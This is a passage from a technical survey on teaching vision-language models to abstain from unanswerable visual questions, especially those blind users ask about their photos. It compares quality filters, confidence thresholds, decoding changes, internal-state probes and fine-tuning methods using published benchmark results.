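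The last two rows are based on the assumption that the organizers didn't change the scoring between 2020 and 2022. If they didn't, the 12-point rise since 2018 is mostly real progress, although the test questions were not all the same. But if "answerable" was the positive class by then, a random ranking would have scored about 71%, and 83.78% would be a modest result.

The 2022 result seems to be the highest published score, even though the challenge has continued. Gurari and colleagues held its workshop again in June 2026, and by then it covered videos as well as images. Newer image networks would very likely beat that score, but researchers have mostly turned to making the answering model itself abstain.

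*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) measured how well CLIP recognized objects in photos taken by blind and low-vision people. Blur, unusual viewpoints and rotation each lowered the accuracy of all ten versions of a small CLIP model. If blur changes CLIP's output in a recognizable way, a classifier can use that change as a sign that a question is unanswerable. But it will probably be less reliable on photos that are blurry yet still legible, where a good decision matters most.

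### Using photo quality as a shortcut

A developer might ignore the question and reject photos that are too poor to recognize. Ohata, Kitada and Iyatomi (2022), in *Feedback is Needed for Retakes*, trained a detector to do this on the labels from Chiu and colleagues. It predicts how many of five workers would call a photo unrecognizable and rejects the photo if that number is above a cut-off. The researchers chose the cut-off on separate photos, aiming to catch those that at least two workers had called unrecognizable. With "unrecognizable" as the positive class, the area under the detector's precision-recall curve was 80.9%, about the same as the 80.0% reported in 2020. Captions scored better after the detector removed 610 of the 3,875 test photos, but dropping the hardest photos would raise the average score of almost any captioning system.

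The detector wrongly rejected a photo of a white sock above a black area. Four of the five workers could tell what it showed, but the detector predicted that 3.5 of them could not. If the user had asked what color the sock was, the app would have refused an easy question.

Even a detector that works perfectly will make the opposite mistake of letting unanswerable questions through, because it doesn't take the question as input. It would pass the sharp photo from the VizWiz user who asked for an expiration date. It also can't flag "What will I do tomorrow", a VizWiz question quoted by Le and colleagues that no photo could answer.

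Data from Chiu and colleagues show how often each mistake would occur. The first four rows below use people's labels, so they show how a perfect quality detector would perform. The last row shows the classifier that also reads the question. Its share of blocked answerable questions is calculated from its recall and F1.

| What the app rejects | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions blocked |
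|---|---|---|
| Photos people couldn't recognize | 30.2% | 8.5% |
| Blurry photos | 58.2% | 34.1% |
| Misframed photos | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| Every photo without a "no faults" label | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| Questions the 2020 classifier calls unanswerable | 82.3% | About 24% |

The 2020 classifier caught more unanswerable questions than the strictest quality rule and blocked far fewer answerable ones, even though the quality rules used human labels. The classifier still made errors, but only the rule in the first row blocked fewer answerable questions.

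Models can sometimes answer correctly from photos that look bad to people. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) altered images in controlled ways and found that models sometimes did better on versions that looked worse to people. A filter that rejected every photo with a fault would have discarded all 1,130 poor product photos in the study by Garg and colleagues, including about 846 from which GPT-4.1 named the product correctly.

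### When a separate classifier is worth using

The main arguments for a separate classifier are speed and lower computing requirements. *VisionAssist* (2026), which presents an open-source phone assistant, explains that full VLMs often need more memory and computing power than current smartphones have, so most apps use lighter models or send the photo to a remote server. A classifier on the phone could respond before the upload begins, which would save time on a slow connection. It would also keep rejected photos off the server, which matters if they show private mail.

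The classifier also has to be small. The model from Le and colleagues took up about 2,400 MB. Without pretraining, a 460 MB version scored 56.4%, compared with 59.0% for the large one. Pretraining added 18 points to the large version's score. A small network with good pretraining might therefore work well, but Le and colleagues didn't test one.

The main weakness is that the classifier doesn't account for what the answering model can read. Because it learned from the 2018 labels, it will block a question about a smudged date even if a current VLM could read the date, and the developer won't find out because the VLM never receives the photo. Conversely, the classifier would let through sideways photos, which people can read easily but Molmo often got wrong. A developer could train the classifier on the answering model's own mistakes instead, but would have to retrain it for each new model.

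*CLIP-UP* (2025) uses CLIP to measure how well the image and the text match, then feeds the result into the VLM as an extra input rather than using it to block the question. The VLM can then use both this result and the image to respond, and its original weights stay the same.

Instead of using a second model, a developer could predict answerability from the answering model's internal signals, but these vary in quality. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) tested signals from InstructBLIP, an older VLM, and found them barely better than chance. He and Chen had more success with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

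In an app that already uses a strong VLM, a separate classifier is probably best used only to catch photos that are black, covered by a finger or blurred beyond recognition. The developer would set the cut-off so that the classifier rarely blocks anything else and leave the harder decisions to the VLM. The SIFT classifier came close to this with a technique far older than VLMs, though about one in eight of the photos it flagged were still recognizable.

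## Adding abstention without retraining the model

Developers can get the answering model to abstain without adding a separate classifier or changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can add an instruction to the question, withhold low-confidence answers, change how the model picks its words, or alter its internal state while it reads the photo.

### Telling the model that it may decline

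The simplest method is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "If the photo doesn't show the answer, reply UNKNOWN." This needs no training data, adds almost no computing time and works with closed models. The model reads the instruction along with the question, which makes "UNKNOWN" a more likely answer. In the tests on VizWiz questions and simulated videos described earlier, such instructions made models abstain on far more unanswerable questions. The number of extra abstentions on answerable questions ranged from almost none to a great many.

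In *Dr. No*, an instruction to refuse when the evidence was insufficient made one model almost stop answering. The model was LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, an open VLM from 2024, tested on the multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA, which already lists "Unanswerable" among the options. The instruction raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 93.8%, but cut accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%. On MM-UPD items with a missing option, an abstention instruction improved results, raising the share of pairs on which the model both answered the intact item and abstained on the broken one from 24.6% to 37.7%.

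The best wording also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues tried four phrases for abstaining in their dish-naming test of 2,424 photos. They wanted a model to abstain when it failed to name the dish in ten attempts and didn't rank the right name first.

| Phrase for abstaining | LLaVA-Mistral, dishes named correctly | LLaVA-Mistral, abstention recall | Qwen3.5-4B, dishes named correctly | Qwen3.5-4B, abstention recall |
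|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.9% | 0.7% | 51.3% | 0% |
| "UNKNOWN" | 28.4% | 30.2% | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| "UNCLEAR" | 17.4% | 73.6% | 41.4% | 60.3% |
| "UNSURE" | 17.5% | 74.5% | 45.6% | 49.4% |
| "I cannot identify it" | 8.8% | 94.7% | 53.4% | 8.6% |

Of the four phrases, "I cannot identify it" made LLaVA-Mistral most cautious but Qwen3.5 least cautious. Gemma-3, another open model, abstained at most once with any phrase, although it responded to an instruction on VizWiz. A developer who switches models therefore has to test the wording again, preferably on photos from blind users.

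### When an answer is worth the risk

An instruction gives the developer little control over how cautious the model is. A confidence threshold gives more, because the developer can set it according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and abstaining scores 0, as in effective reliability. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is:

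*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c* = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means:

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If *c* is 1, the threshold is 1/2, so the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If *c* is 10, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose the model has an answer with an 80% chance of being right. It should give that answer to a question about the color of a shirt, where *c* might be 1, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the question is about a dose of medicine and *c* is 10, the expected score is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the model should abstain.

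Abstaining also inconveniences the user if they have to take another photo. If the penalty for this is *d*, the threshold becomes (*c* − *d*) ÷ (1 + *c*). When *d* is 0.1, the two thresholds fall only to 45% and 90%.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a model reports 95% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time, they all pass the 91% threshold and lose an average of 1.2 points each. A developer who doesn't trust the scores can try many thresholds on labeled questions and keep the one with the best average result, as Whitehead and colleagues did. With this method, the confidence scores only have to rank right answers above wrong ones.

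### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest score is the likelihood of the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a model gives "March" a probability of 0.6 and then "12" a probability of 0.5, the likelihood of "March 12" is 0.3. This requires no extra runs of the model if its probabilities are available, but long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Synonyms also split the probability. A model that assigns a total probability of 0.9 to a can containing cola might give 0.5 to "cola" and 0.4 to "Coke".

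Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. It works with closed models but multiplies the cost. Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues (2024), in *Selectively Answering Visual Questions*, took ten answers to each of about 4,000 VizWiz questions and compared several scores:

- Repetition is the share of samples that give the most common answer.
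- Diversity, despite its name, is higher when there are fewer different answers. It is 1 minus the number of different answers divided by the number of samples.
- Avg BLEU measures how much wording the different answers share and gives more weight to answers with a higher likelihood.

If the ten answers are "March 12" five times, "12 March" three times and "March" twice, repetition is 50% and diversity is 70%, although eight of them give the same date. Avg BLEU gives partial credit for the shared words.

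The table shows the share of its answers that each model could keep while reaching the accuracy in the column heading.

| Score | LLaVA 13B, 80% accuracy | Flamingo 3B, 60% accuracy | BLIP-2, 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 20.8% | 22.1% | 26.2% |
| Repetition | 28.4% | 7.9% | 45.9% |
| Diversity | 8.7% | 11.4% | 49.2% |
| Avg BLEU | 33.3% | 18.1% | 41.0% |

The best score differed for each model. These shares also leave out questions the model called "unanswerable". LLaVA answered only about 34% of all questions, so its 33.3% share is about 11% of the total. Eisenschlos and colleagues also used a lenient standard, counting an answer as right if it matched any of the ten crowd workers' answers. Even so, with any of the four scores, a right answer from LLaVA ranked above a wrong one only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

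More recent results on UNK-VQA don't show a clear winner either. *Dr. No* compares six confidence scores by the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, which is high only if both are high. Thresholding these scores gave harmonic means between 36.4% and 37.3%, barely above the 35.2% without a threshold.

Another weakness of relying on agreement between samples is that they all come from the same model. If training has made 350 degrees the model's most likely answer for an oven temperature, it could give that answer ten times for a photo where the dial is unreadable.

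### Training a selector

Whitehead and colleagues trained a small network, called a selector, to predict how accurate the model's answer would be. Its inputs are the model's internal representations of the photo, the question and the two combined, along with the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The classifiers in the previous section instead predict whether a person could answer the question from the photo. The team trained the selector on 86,000 questions from VQA 2.0 that were not used to train the answering model.

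For CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models tested, the selector raised coverage at 1% risk from 6.8% to 15.6%. The gain was much smaller when more errors were acceptable, from 82.3% to 82.7% at 20% risk. A perfect selector would have reached 65.7% coverage at 1% risk, so this selector still withheld most of the model's correct answers.

The selector's advantage also grew with the cost of a wrong answer. The table gives CLIP-ViL's effective reliability, multiplied by 100.

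| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering everything | Threshold on the model's own probability | Threshold on the selector's score | Questions answered with the selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 79.1% |
| 10 | −153.3 | 21.9 | 25.9 | 39.6% |
| 100 | −2,162.8 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 11.4% |

On validation data, predicting partial accuracy gave 12.9% coverage at 1% risk, compared with 6.5% for predicting only "right" or "wrong". At the same risk, a selector given only the image had 0% coverage, and one given only the question had 0.02%. The image alone might be more useful on VizWiz, where photo quality varies far more than in VQA 2.0.

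Training a selector on the answering model's own training questions is risky because the model may have memorized those answers. The selector would then see few mistakes and learn to accept nearly every answer. Dancette and colleagues avoided this by dividing the training data into parts and training several copies of the model, each with one part left out. They recorded which of the left-out questions each copy got wrong and trained the selector on those results. Coverage at 1% risk was 18.4% with CLIP-ViL and 32.9% with the stronger OFA-Large. A developer who uses a closed VLM can't train such copies.

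### Why a threshold stops working on unfamiliar photos

A suitable confidence threshold depends on how often answers at a given confidence are right, and this can change with the photos. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 10, and abstaining scores 0. If answers above the threshold are right 95% of the time when a developer tests on sharp photos, they average 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points. On blurry photos, answers above the same threshold might be right only 70% of the time and lose 2.3 points on average. If a fifth of the answers came from blurry photos, the overall average would fall to about −0.1, and abstaining on every question would be better.

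Whitehead and colleagues found that thresholds worked well on new questions from the same dataset. Dancette and colleagues mixed in questions from AdVQA, which people had written to fool VQA models. When these made up only 10% of the questions, models using thresholds on their own probabilities could answer fewer than 5% of questions at 1% risk. With the selector trained with the copies, they could answer 25.4%. Training a selector on both familiar data and another kind of unfamiliar data worked no better than training it on familiar data alone.

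These were difficult questions rather than bad photos, so the size of the drop may be different on VizWiz. Still, a developer should choose the threshold using recent photos from blind users and check it again after changing the model or the app.

### Recovering needless abstentions

A strict threshold can make a model abstain too often to be useful. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) found in *Selective "Selective Prediction"* that BLIP-2, when limited to 10% risk, answered fewer than 4% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a test that requires outside knowledge. It withheld 94% of its right answers.

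Their method, ReCoVERR, looks for more evidence before abstaining. In one example, BLIP-2 was asked how many colors the floor tiles had and answered "two" with low confidence. ReCoVERR then followed these steps:

1. It turned the answer into a statement, such as "The floor tiles have two colors."
2. It collected facts about the picture from an object detector and a captioning model.
3. GPT-3.5 wrote follow-up questions, such as what colors the tiles were, and BLIP-2 answered "red and white" with high confidence.
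4. It kept an answer only if the confidence was high enough for the chosen risk limit. At a 10% limit, that meant at least 90%.
5. A language model checked whether each fact affected the truth of the statement, and whether the relevant facts together implied it. If the probability was at least 90%, ReCoVERR gave the original answer. Otherwise, it repeated the search for up to ten rounds and then abstained.

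With a 20% risk limit, ReCoVERR raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage on A-OKVQA from 59.3% to 72.7%, and 19.5% of the answers were wrong. With a 10% limit, coverage rose from 25.1% to 45.4%, but the error rate of 11.3% exceeded the limit. When Srinivasan and colleagues tested BLIP-2 on another dataset, OK-VQA, using settings from A-OKVQA, the error rate was 25.7%, above the 20% limit.

ReCoVERR depends heavily on the confidence of the follow-up answers. When the researchers accepted answers with only 50% confidence, BLIP-2's error rate on A-OKVQA rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. The method can also ask up to 100 follow-up questions, which would be slow for someone waiting in a shop.

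Srinivasan and colleagues did not test ReCoVERR on VizWiz. The method seems best suited to photos that contain the evidence but require some reasoning, like the one of the floor tiles. If an expiration date is outside the frame, follow-up questions can't recover it. Facts such as "the carton contains milk" should not be enough to confirm a date, but the method relies on a language model to recognize this.

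### Changing how the model picks its words

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) tries to reduce invented details by comparing two predictions at every step. The model predicts the next piece of text once from the original photo and once from a copy with added noise. If "Toast" is just as likely with the noisy copy, the model is probably relying on habit, so VCD favors words that the original photo makes more likely. Its score for each word is:

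*c* + α(*c* − *r*)

Here, *c* is the word's log probability given the original photo (no longer the penalty for an error), *r* is its log probability given the noisy copy, and α sets the strength of the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues found that one way VCD removes abstentions is by considering only words that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely word. None of the 875 abstention words they examined passed this filter without an abstention instruction, but about a third did with one.

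The comparison can then lower the score for abstaining. Let *g* and *h* be the values for the original and noisy photos when the instruction is included. VCD's score becomes *g* + α(*g* − *h*). A model allowed to abstain is often more likely to do so when the photo is noisy. *h* is then larger than *g*, so VCD lowers the score, as if the original photo didn't support abstaining. This penalty makes little sense for abstention, because "I can't tell" should become more likely as a photo gets worse.

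Zhang and colleagues' corrected score is:

*g* + α(*c* − *r*)

The instruction now affects only *g*, the prediction from the original photo. The comparison between the original and noisy photos uses *c* and *r*, which don't include the instruction. The filter uses *g* so that abstention words can pass.

In one example, LLaVA-Mistral was asked to name a dish, beef carpaccio, that it had failed to name in ten attempts. The table compares two possible first words of its answer, "Toast" and a word that begins an abstention. Each number is the log-probability of the abstention word minus that of "Toast", so a positive number means the abstention word is more likely.

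| Photo | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *c*: −12.5625 | *g*: 1.4375 |
| Noisy copy | *r*: −11.5469 | *h*: 3.0625 |

With α at 1, the two scores are:

VCD with the instruction: 1.4375 + (1.4375 − 3.0625) = −0.1875

Corrected score: 1.4375 + (−12.5625 + 11.5469) = 0.4219

VCD wrongly chooses "Toast", while the corrected score leads to an abstention. But *g* alone also favors abstaining, so a simple instruction without VCD would have avoided the mistake too.

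IP-VCD and IP-M3ID, the two methods compared earlier on LLaVA-Mistral, are based on the corrected score. For comparison, IP-VCD uses the noisy photo and IP-M3ID uses no photo. Across nine open models tested on 512 VizWiz questions, IP-VCD raised decision utility by an average of 7.41 points over the best competing method for each model, and IP-M3ID raised it by 8.35.

The instruction probably accounts for much of this gain. Only one of the competing methods was designed to abstain, and the others didn't receive an abstention instruction. The comparison on the dish photos was fairer because it used the same "UNKNOWN" instruction throughout. There, IP-VCD did better than the instruction alone on six of the nine models and worse on three. On average, it scored only about 0.8 points higher than ordinary VCD with the instruction.

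The methods also made models abstain too often on VizWiz. With IP-VCD, Qwen3-VL correctly abstained on 117 of 166 unanswerable questions, up from 27, but it also abstained on 58 of 346 answerable questions, up from 1. Its answer score fell from 37.5% to 27.2%. With a 10-point penalty for each wrong answer, always abstaining would score higher than either method on all nine models.

IP-VCD needs three predictions for every piece of text instead of one, and took about 1.4 times as long as VCD with the instruction. It also needs the probabilities of all possible next words, which developers can usually get only from open models.

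### Using the model's internal signals

ReFrain needs only one prediction. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang behind IP-VCD) presents it as a method designed to add abstention while losing as few correct answers as possible. Just before a model begins to reply, it scores every possible first piece of text. ReFrain combines these scores into an answerability score using a linear probe, a weighted sum whose weights come from labeled examples. If the answerability score is below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the answer with "none of the above". It never changes one ordinary answer to another.

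The developer chooses the threshold by limiting how many correct answers ReFrain may lose on a separate set of questions. The table shows results on MM-UPD for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which Zhang had first fine-tuned to answer this kind of question.

| Threshold | Unanswerable items correctly declined | Correct answers lost, among 5,626 answerable items |
|---|---|---|
| No ReFrain | 54.63% | 0 |
| Limit of zero lost answers | 61.94% | 0 |
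| Limit of 0.5% | 74.05% | 8 |
| The probe's default threshold | 92.16% | 298 |

Fine-tuning the same model to abstain reached 87.47%, but lost 140 correct answers and corrected 33 wrong ones.

A limit on withheld correct answers keeps the model from abstaining too often but may allow too many guesses. With the default threshold, the model correctly declined about 915 more unanswerable items than with the 0.5% limit, but it also withheld 290 more correct answers. If a guess does at least as much harm as withholding a correct answer, the default threshold is the better choice here.

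With a limit of zero, the chance that a new group of images loses a correct answer is also bounded. The threshold can't be higher than the lowest score of any correct answer in the 183 groups used to set it, so a new group can lose a correct answer only if that answer scores even lower. If all the groups are drawn in the same way, the chance of this is at most 1 in 184. The bound doesn't apply to other kinds of photos.

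The probe may also rely partly on the answer options instead of the image, since He and Chen found that the options in MM-UPD often reveal the label. Zhang also tested the frozen system on new questions about science diagrams. With the 0.5% limit, ReFrain raised correct abstention from about 22% to 66% and lost none of the correct answers. But some of these unanswerable items also had an option removed, so the probe could have relied on the options here too.

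*Dr. No* describes a more invasive method that changes the model's internal state before it replies. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers compared cases where LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B correctly abstained with cases where it correctly answered, and found features that were more active in one group than the other. While the model reads a new photo and question, the method strengthens three abstention features and weakens three answering features. It makes a larger change if the abstention features are already active, which is meant to limit needless abstentions.

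On UNK-VQA, this raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. It was 37.3% with the best confidence threshold and 38.2% with a simpler method that changed the internal state without a sparse autoencoder, so the sparse autoencoder features added little.

On MM-UPD, the share of pairs with both items right rose from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question didn't fit the image, and from 24.6% to 30.2% when the correct option was missing. In the second case, a simple threshold on the answer's probability did better, reaching 41.3%. The researchers suggest that the features mainly detect a mismatch between the image, the question and the options. A question about the dose fits a photo of a medicine label even when the label is blurry, so these features might not respond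 to the blur. Neither ReFrain nor *Dr. No* has results on blurry photos or on photos taken by blind people.

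## Training the model to abstain

Unlike the methods in the previous section, training changes the model's weights, so that the model can abstain without an added instruction or filter. Much of the 2026 work starts from the hypothesis that models fail to abstain because training has rewarded them only for answering, even though their internal states already differ between answerable and unanswerable questions.

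### What the hidden states contain

He and Chen tested the first half of this claim on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with questions from VAD-R. They recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, just before the model would have begun its reply. At each layer, they averaged the states for answerable training questions and the states for unanswerable ones, and drew a line through the two averages. A new question's score is its position along that line:

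score = (*h* − *m*) · *d* ÷ σ

Here, *h* is the hidden state for the new question, *m* is the midpoint between the two averages, *d* is the direction from the unanswerable average to the answerable one, and σ is the spread of the training scores. A positive score means the question is on the answerable side.

They drew one line from plain questions and another from the yes/no prompt that asks whether the question can be answered from the image. When they placed the plain-question states from layer 31 on the yes/no line, the AUROC was 90.01%, meaning a randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 90% of the time. The yes/no states reached 91.95% on the same line. Yet the model abstained on only 13.3% of the unanswerable questions when given plain test questions.

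A simple calculation can recover most of the answerability labels from the model's hidden state, even when the prompt doesn't ask whether the question can be answered. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it replies. He and Chen also trained the model to bring its plain-question scores closer to its yes/no scores. Action accuracy, the share of questions on which the model correctly chose to answer or abstain, rose only from 76.67% to 77.33%, or two more questions out of 300.

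The signal may also be only weakly related to missing evidence in general. In the same paper, a probe trained on VAD-R using the model's scores for the first word of its output had an AUROC (where chance is 50%) of 90.71% on VAD-R's test questions, but 57.07% on TUBench and 55.55% on UNK-VQA. Much of what the probe learned was probably specific to VAD-R, whose unanswerable questions mostly concern objects that are too small or partly hidden.

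### Why ordinary training favors answering

He and Chen hypothesize the second half of the claim, that training rewards answering. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gives a mathematical argument for a similar claim. Ordinary training penalizes a model for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. The best possible model that ignores the image receives a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it, and the difference equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

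The more predictable the answers in the training data, the less a model gains from using the photo. Suppose the answer to "Is the light on?" is yes in 90% of the training photos, and the photo always settles the question. A model that ignores the photo and gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average penalty only 0.47 bits above that of a perfect model. If the answers were evenly split, the difference would be 1 bit. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never penalizes a confident answer about one.

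An experiment in the same paper supports the argument. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with their correct images, then tested it with blank and wrong images. In 96.4% of cases, it answered as if the image supported the question, up from 44.7% before fine-tuning. But telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%, so the habit of giving short, direct answers may explain much of the increase.

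Rewarding only accuracy can also weaken a model's reliance on the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar and Murali (2026) tested models on medical questions using the correct image, a blank image or an image from another question. Reinforcement learning with images improved accuracy but made the answers less sensitive to the image. On one test, PathVQA, a model trained the same way on text alone scored higher with mismatched images than with the correct ones.

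### Fine-tuning on refusals

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of abstention. Each example contains a photo, a question and the desired reply, and training makes that reply more likely. For an unanswerable question, the reply might be "I cannot answer", with or without an explanation of what is missing. The data must include answerable questions too, or the model could learn to abstain on every question. He and Chen used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

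They compared four reply formats on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. "Reasoning" means that the model writes out its reasoning before the reply.

| Format | Answerable questions attempted | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| Short reply with reasoning | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Detailed reply | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| Detailed reply with reasoning | 88.0% | 65.3% |

The model learned very little from short refusals, perhaps because "I cannot answer" doesn't refer to anything in the photo. With reasoning added, the model abstained far more often but also declined nearly one in five answerable questions. Detailed replies gave a better balance, though the model still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

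Fine-tuning can also turn correct answers into abstentions, though how much accuracy drops, if at all, depends on the test. In Zhang's comparison with ReFrain in the previous section, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.9 points. On new science diagrams, the same model lost only 4 correct answers and corrected 5.

### Making the decision before the reply

Rep2Act, a method by He and Chen, makes the model choose between two tokens, A for "answerable" and U for "unanswerable", before it writes anything else. The model then writes its reasoning and its answer or refusal, which both depend on that token. Training adds three losses, or penalties, to the usual text-prediction loss.

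The routing loss trains a small classifier, called the routing head, that reads the hidden states of the layers where the two classes are easiest to separate:

routing loss = −log(probability of the correct label)

If the head gives an unanswerable question a 70% chance of being unanswerable, the loss is 0.36. At 20%, it is 1.61.

The margin loss applies to the scores the model itself gives to the two tokens, *v*(A) and *v*(U):

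margin loss = max(0, 1 − *s* × [*v*(A) − *v*(U)])

*s* is 1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones. Suppose a user asks for a dose that the photo doesn't show, and the model gives A a score of 2.4 and U a score of 2.0. The model would choose A, and the loss is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. If training changes the scores to 1.9 and 2.5, the model chooses U, but the loss is still 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The loss reaches zero only when U's score exceeds A's score by at least 1. A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73% for U.

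The route-contrastive loss addresses replies that contradict the token, such as an invented dose after U. Training feeds the correct reply through the model twice, once after the correct token and once after the wrong one, and measures how unlikely the model finds the text each time. Let *g* be the average increase in this measure when the token is wrong, with the reasoning and the final reply counting equally:

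route-contrastive loss = max(0, 0.1 − *g*)

If the wrong token raises the measure by 0.05 for the reasoning and 0.07 for the reply, *g* is 0.06 and the loss is 0.04. Training therefore continues until the correct reply clearly depends on the correct token.

The total is:

total loss = text loss + routing loss + 0.2 × margin loss + route-contrastive loss

He and Chen first train the routing head alone, then train it together with a small set of weights added to the model. For each new question, Rep2Act takes a weighted average of the head's probability for A and the model's own. If the average is at least 50%, Rep2Act inserts A; otherwise, it inserts U.

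On VAD-R, Rep2Act raised the action accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 56.67% to 86.33%, and that of the 7B version from 59.33% to 88.67%. After training, the 3B model declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 13.3% of the answerable ones, none of which it had declined before. If those rates held for 100 VizWiz questions, it would decline about 25 of the 29 unanswerable ones and about 9 of the 71 answerable ones. On three ordinary tests of visual understanding, its accuracy fell by no more than 0.38 points, so the training may do less harm when the evidence is easier to see.

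Much of the benefit for the 7B model was available without this training. A probe on the unchanged model classified 87.33% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.33% for Rep2Act, a difference of three questions. The gap was larger for the 3B model, where the probe scored 80.67% and Rep2Act scored 87.33%.

Removing the margin and route-contrastive losses shows how much each contributes to the 3B result.

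| Training | Action accuracy | Replies that match the token |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on detailed replies, without a token | 77.67% | – |
| Rep2Act without either loss | 73.00% | 95.67% |
| With the margin loss only | 78.33% | 89.00% |
| With the route-contrastive loss only | 78.00% | 99.67% |
| With both | 86.33% | 99.33% |

Without the margin loss or the route-contrastive loss, Rep2Act did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. With only one of them, it did about as well. The margin loss improved the model's decisions but made its replies contradict them more often, and the route-contrastive loss corrected this. Giving the margin loss too much weight also hurt performance, because the model began to favor answering.

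### How far Rep2Act transfers

He and Chen also tested the 3B model on TUBench without further training. The table gives F1 scores for abstention, with the last column calculated for a system that always abstains.

| Part of TUBench | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | With Rep2Act | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.0% | 42.1% | 61.7% |
| General visual questions | 69.1% | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Geometry | 23.2% | 40.1% | 66.7% |
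| Tables | 19.0% | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Average | 29.6% | 53.3% | 65.4% |

Rep2Act's average F1 is slightly above GPT-4o's (52.2%) and slightly below GPT-4o mini's (53.5%), both models from 2024. But a model that always abstained would score higher than all three, so F1 is a poor measure here. Accuracy is more informative, and it rose from 59.2% to 64.9%. F1 rose most on tables, where blank cells reveal the label, and did not rise on general visual questions, which are the closest to what blind people ask.

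On UNK-VQA, Rep2Act raised action accuracy from 50.64% to 55.38%, but a model that called every question unanswerable would score 53.8%. Most of what the model learned on VAD-R therefore didn't transfer to UNK-VQA.

The photos in VAD-R come from DOCCI, a collection of images with detailed descriptions, not from blind users. He and Chen also added 1,703 unanswerable questions from VizWiz and 1,703 answerable science questions to the training data. A model could have learned to tell these two sets apart by the kind of picture, so the researchers used them only to train the text that follows the A/U choice. They report no results on VizWiz questions, so Rep2Act's effect on blind people's photos is unknown.

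### Training on blank and wrong images

Another approach keeps the question the same and changes the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* calls this support completion, because it adds kinds of input that ordinary training data lack. Its method, TIDE, pairs each of 3,000 training questions with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. The model learns to answer when given the correct image and to decline when given any of the other three. The ten fields include medical images, documents and text in everyday scenes.

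Before this stage, TIDE trains the part of the model that connects images to text, teaching it to match questions with their correct images. This step seems to matter little, since adding it did not change the result on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The researchers trained 15 versions of ten models, including Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. When given a blank or wrong image, the original models answered as if it supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. Training reduced this to between 2.9% and 18.1%. These rates are probably overestimates, because people who checked a sample of the answers that the automatic judge flagged as unsupported confirmed only about 60% of them.

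Retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets showed which examples mattered. Lower is better in every column.

| Training examples | Answered, black image | Answered, wrong image, same field | Answered, wrong image, other field | Declined, correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
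| Correct and wrong, same field | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Correct and wrong, other field | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Correct images with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training on black images taught the model only to decline black images. Training on wrong images from the same field taught it more, presumably because the model has to compare the details of the image with the question. In the last row, which is the most relevant to ordinary refusal training, the model learned to decline unanswerable questions about correct images but still answered most questions that came with a wrong or blank image.

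Training also made the models decline many questions they could have answered, and the rate was hard to predict. Four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random starting point, declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of the questions with a correct image. Two runs of InternVL3-8B declined 6.2% and 44.3%. In the run that declined 44.3%, accuracy on questions with a correct image fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

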